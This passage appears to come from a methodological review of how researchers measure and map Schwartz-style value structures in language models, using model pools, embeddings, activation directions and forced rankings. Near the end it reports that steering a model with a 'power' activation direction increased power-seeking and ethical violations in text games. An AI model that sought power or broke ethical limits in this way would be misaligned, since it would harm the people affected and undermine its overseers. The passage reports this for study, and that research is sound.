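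Researchers can also build the same adjustment into the task. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models rank 140 moral statements and then divided each ranking into nine columns of fixed size, with eight statements in each outermost column and 28 in the middle. The column scores in every ranking therefore have the same mean and spread. But a model with hardly any preferences still has to fill the outermost columns, so its weak or random distinctions look as strong as another model's firm ones.

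### Choosing the pool

Unlike a national survey, a survey of language models has no agreed population to sample from. A developer may offer several versions and sizes of one model, and other people may publish hundreds of fine-tunes (copies they have trained further). Researchers have to decide which of these to count as separate respondents.

Zheng and colleagues chose 12 models by a stated rule, taking a flagship, a widely used model and an older or smaller one from each of four families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen). This keeps any one family from dominating, but 12 models are too few for a map across models, and they didn't draw one. They mapped the statements separately for each model, using ten runs at each of two temperatures, so their maps show how answers vary between runs. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking in every run, so there was no map for either. The other models' maps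 agreed only weakly with the map from 35 people, with Procrustes correlations of 0.37 at most.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 693 "subjects", made by combining 33 models with 21 prompts. Twenty of the prompts were value anchors, each describing an assistant with one particular desire, and the last was a default instruction. Each subject answered 123 questions from people seeking advice, and another language model rated the values in the replies. A principal component analysis gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

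This sample mixes a model pool with personas. The correlations across all 693 rows don't show how much of the structure comes from differences between the models and how much from the anchors, which cover Schwartz's whole list. Using only the 33 default rows would isolate the differences between models, but 33 rows are too few for a stable analysis of 123 values.

Ye and colleagues also place their five factors on a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, and conclude that the data have a circular structure. But five factors have only ten correlations, and the unrestricted form of the circular model they cite estimates at least ten parameters: four relative angles, five communalities (the share of each factor's variance that the circle accounts for) and one or more coefficients for how correlations fall with distance. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence of a circular structure.

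When they tested Schwartz's own categories, the fit index CFI was 0.23 for the ten values and 0.56 for the four regions, far below the usual threshold of 0.90. Their five factors reached 0.68, which is still poor. The comparison favours the five factors, which they derived from half of the same measurements, whereas they assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories by the similarity of the words. Schwartz's categories may also have fit poorly because some values were assigned to the wrong category.

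The list of 33 models shows how easily a pool can become lopsided. Seven are versions of Qwen1.5, ranging from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, so size differences strongly influence the correlations. Another seven are based on Meta's Llama 2, although only one has Llama in its name. Research groups made the other six, four Tulu and two Vicuna models, by training Llama 2 further.

Researchers can also use a pool to map the models themselves. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 150,000 queries each and scored the answers on the ten original values. They placed the models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in the same space, then drew a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar profiles close together. The models formed tight groups at the edge of the human population, and closed models lay closer together than open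 ones.

Each point on this map is a model or a person, so the map shows which of them resemble each other, not which values go together. A map of values drawn from the same table could still look like the human one, because correlations don't depend on the averages. But if models are as alike as Zhang and colleagues report, a value map would rest on small differences between them. Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of the 21 models they list each varied less in their answers than any national population. That finding compares variation within one model to variation between people, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ from each other.

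### How many independent models a pool contains

If the true correlation between two values is zero, the observed correlation will fall between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of samples of 50 independent models. For a sample of 35, the number of models that completed the value questionnaire in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, the range is about ±0.33. Many correlations between values in humans are no larger than that.

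Models from one developer are not independent, however, since they often share training data, methods and rules of conduct. Suppose the 50 models form ten families of five, and that models from one family correlate at 0.5. For the average rating of a value, the correction for grouped samples used earlier gives an effective number of

50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 17.

The loss is smaller for a correlation between two values. Family resemblance makes chance correlations larger only if relatives resemble each other on both values, so the two within-family correlations are multiplied. If both are 0.5, the effective number is

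50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 25.

The table gives the results for other degrees of resemblance. The last column shows the range in which 95% of observed correlations would fall if the true correlation were zero.

| Correlation within families | Effective number for a mean | Effective number for a correlation | Range for a true correlation of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | ±0.28 |
| 0.3 | 23 | 37 | ±0.33 |
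| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | ±0.40 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 12 | ±0.58 |

Plisiecki and colleagues' pool of 50 models includes seven from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, and one each from five other providers. If each provider is a family and the within-family correlation is 0.5, the 50 models give as much information as about 19 independent models for estimating a mean, and about 27 for estimating a correlation. Keeping one model per provider would leave 16 models and a range of ±0.50 for a correlation.

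How closely models in the same family resemble each other is uncertain and probably depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues measured how far models were from a reference point. Three OpenAI models scored between 1.03 and 1.08, two Claude models scored 0.61 and 0.64, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.51. This suggests strong family resemblance, although two models can be equally far from a reference point in different directions. But Plisiecki and colleagues found marked differences between closely related models from the same provider on the main component of the questionnaire scores. They take this as a sign that the later stages of training matter more than shared origins.

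The uncertainty intervals for the models' positions come from resampling the questionnaires while keeping the same 50 models, so they don't show whether a correlation would hold in another pool of models. Testing that would require resampling whole model families. A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time and redraw the map. If the order of the values changes when, say, the OpenAI models are left out, the map mainly describes how OpenAI's models differ from the rest.

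Random variation in the answers also weakens the correlations. Three items happened to appear twice with identical neutral prompts, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. If that is typical, two values with a true correlation of −0.80 would appear to correlate at −0.44 when each is measured with one item, and at about −0.63 with three. Averaging several runs of each model would reduce this effect, but it can't make up for a shortage of independent models.

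### The case for pools

Each model in a pool is a real system that people can use, so researchers don't have to invent personas for it to imitate. The differences between the models existed before the study began, so the results can be unexpected. In one pool of 50 models, for example, the largest difference was in their stance towards inner experience.

For some purposes, the differences between products matter, and the right sample of models depends on the question. A company choosing a model may want to know whether systems that put more weight on security generally put less on independence. It needs a sample of the models it could buy, with one row for each. A regulator may want to know whether the whole market is drifting in one direction, and might weight each model by its number of users. A researcher who wants to know what training does to values needs several versions from the same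 family, so that they can compare models without differences between developers affecting the result.

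## Value maps made without a sample of respondents

When researchers sample runs, personas or models, they infer the distances between values from how the answers vary. They can also measure these distances directly, from the wording of a questionnaire or the activity inside a model. Maps made this way need neither personas nor random variation, so they are a useful check on the sampled ones. They show that a program can reproduce much of the value circle without answering any questions.

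### Distances between questionnaire items

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Pellert and colleagues ran the 57 items of the PVQ-RR through five such models, averaged the embeddings of the three items for each value, and correlated the 19 averages with one another. The calculation is the same as for human ratings, except that each position in the list takes the place of a respondent. The best model, Linq-Embed-Mistral, produces 4,096 numbers per item, so its data table has 4,096 rows, one for each position.

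Plain embeddings rarely give negative correlations between items, because every item is a short English sentence about what matters to a person, and this similarity outweighs the differences in content. Opposing values therefore correlate less than neighbouring ones, but usually still positively. Some earlier researchers retrained their embedding model to deal with this, and others ignored the signs of the correlations.

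Pellert and colleagues' solution, SQuID, is to average the embeddings of all 57 items and subtract this average from each one. In an invented example with three items, each embedded as four numbers, the average of the plain embeddings is 3, 3, −3, −3.

| Item | Plain embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4, 2, −2, −4 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Universalism | 4, 2, −3, −3 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
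| Power | 1, 5, −4, −2 | −2, 2, −1, 1 |

Before the subtraction, benevolence correlates with universalism at 0.97 and with power at 0.70. Afterwards, the correlations are 0.71 and −0.95.

If each position in the list counts as a respondent, SQuID is the same operation as centring, so it also creates negative correlations between unrelated items. With 57 such items, the average correlation is −1/56. For three of them, this gives a Cronbach's alpha of about −0.06, close to the average of −0.05 that Pellert and colleagues report for random embeddings. Evidence of conflict between values therefore has to come from which pairs are negatively correlated, not from the mere presence of negative correlations.

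The correlations between values from Linq-Embed-Mistral's embeddings match the human ones well. Across the 171 pairs of values, the two sets correlate at 0.74, so the embedding correlations explain 55% of the variance in the human ones. The 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.80 is too narrow because pairs that share a value are not independent.

The researchers then drew an ordinal MDS map and fitted it to the pooled human map with a Procrustes comparison. The congruence was 0.88 on the first dimension and 0.82 on the second. They call this fair similarity, but the second figure is below their own lower limit of 0.85. Only three of the 49 cultural groups fell below that limit. The other four embedding models did worse:

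| Embedding model | Congruence, first dimension | Congruence, second dimension | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Jina | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Most of the models group the three items for a value almost as well as people, whose answers have a mean alpha of 0.70. Arranging the 19 groups in a circle is harder, and only one model comes close. Pellert and colleagues report their main results for the best of five models, so a sixth model chosen in advance might well do worse.

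The circle in the embeddings could also have come from the theory itself. The PVQ-RR is freely available online, so the models may have seen it during training together with explanations of Schwartz's circle. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no hint of what they were trying to reconstruct. Psychologists who had the theory in mind may also have written items for neighbouring values in similar words. Newly written items would help to test the first explanation, and would test both if the people who wrote them didn't know the theory.

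### Directions inside a language model

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* looks for directions in these activations that correspond to Schwartz's ten original values. The researchers collected 26,334 real user questions that touch on values and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into those that express the value and those that don't. The direction for that value is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

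This gives two directions per value, one from the prompted answers and one from the unprompted ones. The researchers use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to split each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the two directions are equally long and point broadly the same way, the shared axis lies halfway between them and the difference axis runs from one towards the other.

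In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components captured 72.5% of the variance in the ten shared axes. Ten unrelated axes, all at right angles to each other, would give 22% (two of nine equal components), so the shared axes are clearly related. But two or three tight clusters of values could also produce a high percentage, so this figure is weak evidence that the values form a circle.

The researchers therefore compared the arrangement of the axes with the theoretical circle. The table gives the agreement for the ten values, calculated as one minus the Procrustes mismatch.

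| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled value names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

The shared axes beat the shuffled names in all three models, but they clearly beat random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. It is unclear why random directions, which contain no information about values, score higher than shuffled names. If random directions are the right baseline, two of the three models show almost no sign of Schwartz's order. The four broad regions fit better, at 0.60 to 0.71, but four points are easy to fit, and random directions reached 0.53 to 0.56.

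On the same scale, the value-anchor personas of Yehudai and colleagues scored 0.71 to 0.88 against the human map, so the circle is much clearer in the answers models give as personas than in these directions. Part of the weaker structure may also come from GPT-4o-mini. If it tends to find benevolence and universalism in the same answers, the directions for these two values will be similar whatever the tested model does.

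The difference axes probably didn't form a circle because the value instruction has much the same effect whichever value it names. When the researchers subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one, the resulting differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476 across values, and their common direction accounted for 48% to 68% of the variance. These differences mostly reflect the presence of an instruction, so they can't be expected to arrange the values.

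*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports that directions for values from the same broad region resembled each other, but so did those for some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's understanding of values conflicts with that of people. A component shared by the directions could also produce this resemblance, as it does in plain embeddings. Suppose the specific parts of two directions have a cosine of −0.5, and both directions also contain the same common part, with twice the squared length of each specific part. The cosine between the full directions would then be 0.5. Subtracting the average direction before comparing the values would show whether the common part was hiding the opposition.

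### Forced rankings of moral statements

Rankings seem to be another way to get a structure from a single respondent, because a statement can move up only if another moves down. In a Q-sort, a method from psychology, people sort statements into columns of fixed size, from least to most important. Zheng and colleagues had 35 people sort the same 140 moral statements that their 12 models ranked.

A single sort gives each statement only one number, its column. This places the statements on a line, where neighbouring statements may have nothing in common except their importance. A map with more dimensions requires several sorts that differ, so the researcher again has to decide who or what the sorters are.

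For the human map, the 35 people did the sorting. Zheng and colleagues correlated each person's sort with everyone else's and found three groups, of 22, 8 and 5 people, whose members had sorted the statements in similar ways. They calculated a typical sort for each group and used each statement's positions in the three typical sorts as its coordinates.

The sorters for each model map were ten runs of one model at one temperature. The coordinates came from a principal component analysis of the differences between the runs, so they describe how the model's sorting varied rather than which statements it ranked highly. A statement that everyone puts in the top column has high coordinates in the human map, but a statement that a model puts there in every run has coordinates of about zero in the model's map, because a standard analysis of this kind removes averages first. If a model shared one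 group's priorities perfectly and repeated them in every run, there would be no differences from which to make a map.

This difference makes the main comparison hard to interpret. The weak Procrustes correlations between model and human maps were highest for the models whose rankings varied most. GPT-5.1, whose runs at temperature 0 correlated with each other at only 0.47, reached 0.37. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose runs were almost identical, reached 0.07. Across the 19 combinations of model and temperature that produced a map, similarity to the human map correlated at −0.82 with agreement between runs. The measure therefore seems to depend heavily on how much chance variation there was to analyse.

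Comparing average rankings avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with that of the human group it resembled most. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities differed greatly from people's on this task. But for GPT-5.1, average rankings under two wordings of the instructions correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. A ranking that changes so much with the instructions can't be a precise measure of the model's priorities.

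The human rankings also have oddities. In one typical sort, the lowest column, which the instructions describe as "extremely unacceptable", includes the statement that a society tolerating widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. Some participants may have judged the situation it describes rather than the principle it states. The statements also cover Schwartz's values unevenly. Forty-two express universalism (concern) and none express stimulation, humility or power (resources), so the study could not have tested the complete value circle even with a better choice of sorters.

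### The argument from word meaning

The embedding result matters most for interpreting persona data. An embedding model has no priorities, so its distances show that universalism and power are far apart, but not which matters more. If such a model can recover most of the circle from the wording of the items, a circle in a respondent's answers doesn't prove that they trade off values in that pattern.

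A language model that plays a persona could use the same information. When told to answer as a person who obeys all rules and laws, it can rate items high if their meaning is similar to that description and low if their meaning is contrary to it. The best value-anchor maps correlated with the human map at 0.95, and the best embedding map at roughly 0.85. Knowledge of how value words relate in language could therefore account for much of the match, even if the model has no priorities that guide what it does.

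One reply to this argument is that people may rely on shared meanings too. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues had 1,086 people in the United Kingdom and Brazil compare the meanings of values. Depending on the study, participants judged similarity directly, sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. They did not rate how important the values were to them in any of these tasks, yet the results corresponded to the spatial arrangement in Schwartz's model.

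Another human study, *Basic human values*, measured how quickly people rate the importance of two values in a row. People rated the second value faster if it was compatible with the first or opposed to it. This suggests that people's memory links values according to their positions on the circle, so rating one value helps prepare people to rate the next. Pellert and colleagues likewise interpret the match between embeddings and human ratings as a sign that both draw on shared meanings.

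If the same semantic knowledge shapes people's answers, it is no reason to dismiss a model's answers. It would be unfair to accept a circular map of values as evidence of real values in people but dismiss the same kind of data from models as wordplay.

But the human evidence goes beyond questionnaires. In the experience-sampling study of everyday acts, the circle appeared for acts people had chosen but not for acts others had imposed on them. Participants rated the same nine values in the same words in both cases, so word meanings alone can't explain the difference. Schwartz's account of conflict within a decision can explain it. Researchers have less evidence of this kind for language models.

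### Separating word meaning from priorities

A first step would be to test whether a persona map reflects anything beyond the wording of the items. For example, stimulation is closer to hedonism in the embedding map than in the human map. If a persona map places stimulation where the human map does, the model has used more than the similarity of the items.

A partial correlation can test this across all 171 pairs of values. If p stands for the persona correlations, h for the human ones and e for those from embeddings, it is

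r(ph·e) = (r(ph) − r(pe)·r(he)) / √[(1 − r(pe)²)(1 − r(he)²)].

Pellert and colleagues' result gives 0.74 for r(he), the agreement between the human correlations and the embeddings. If the persona correlations agreed with the human ones at 0.85 and with the embeddings at 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.64, so the personas would match people well beyond what the wording explains. If those two figures were 0.72 and 0.95 instead, the partial correlation would be only 0.08.

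The embeddings should ideally come from several models, because a weak embedding model would leave part of the wording's effect in the result. Researchers could also have the language model rate the similarity of all 171 pairs of values, as people did in the studies by Coelho and colleagues. Each rating converts directly into a distance, so it doesn't matter if the model gives the same answer every time. The resulting map would show which values the language model rates as similar in meaning, and would be a stricter baseline for that model's persona map.

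Even a high partial correlation would only show that the model has learned facts about people that aren't in the items. Evidence about priorities has to come from behaviour, such as the links between values and behaviour that Yehudai and colleagues examined. Coelho et al. explain that if a behaviour correlates strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall step by step around the circle and may become negative towards the opposite side.

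The choice of behaviour matters. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *Mental representations of values and behaviors*, found that people often see several values in the same behaviour and interpret self-enhancement behaviours in especially varied ways. This may be why values and behaviour often correlate only weakly in people. A weak correlation in a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the same behaviour shows a clear pattern in people.

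Another drawback of persona prompts in such tests is that a model may infer from the prompt how the person ought to behave. Changing the model's activations requires no description of a person. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* added the direction for one value to Qwen2.5-7B's activations while the model answered a values questionnaire. On a six-point scale, the score for that value rose by an average of 1.86 points with the directions from unprompted answers and 2.44 points with those from prompted answers. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games, the power direction increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while the benevolence direction reduced both.

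These directions therefore affect what the model does as well as how it describes itself. To test whether its choices follow the circle, researchers would have to add one direction at a time and measure choices that involve each of the other nine values, in tasks that don't name any values. If strengthening power reduced universalism the most and affected the values in between less, the model's choices would follow the circle under that intervention. To show that the model makes the same trade-offs by default, researchers would have to observe such choices without changing its activations.
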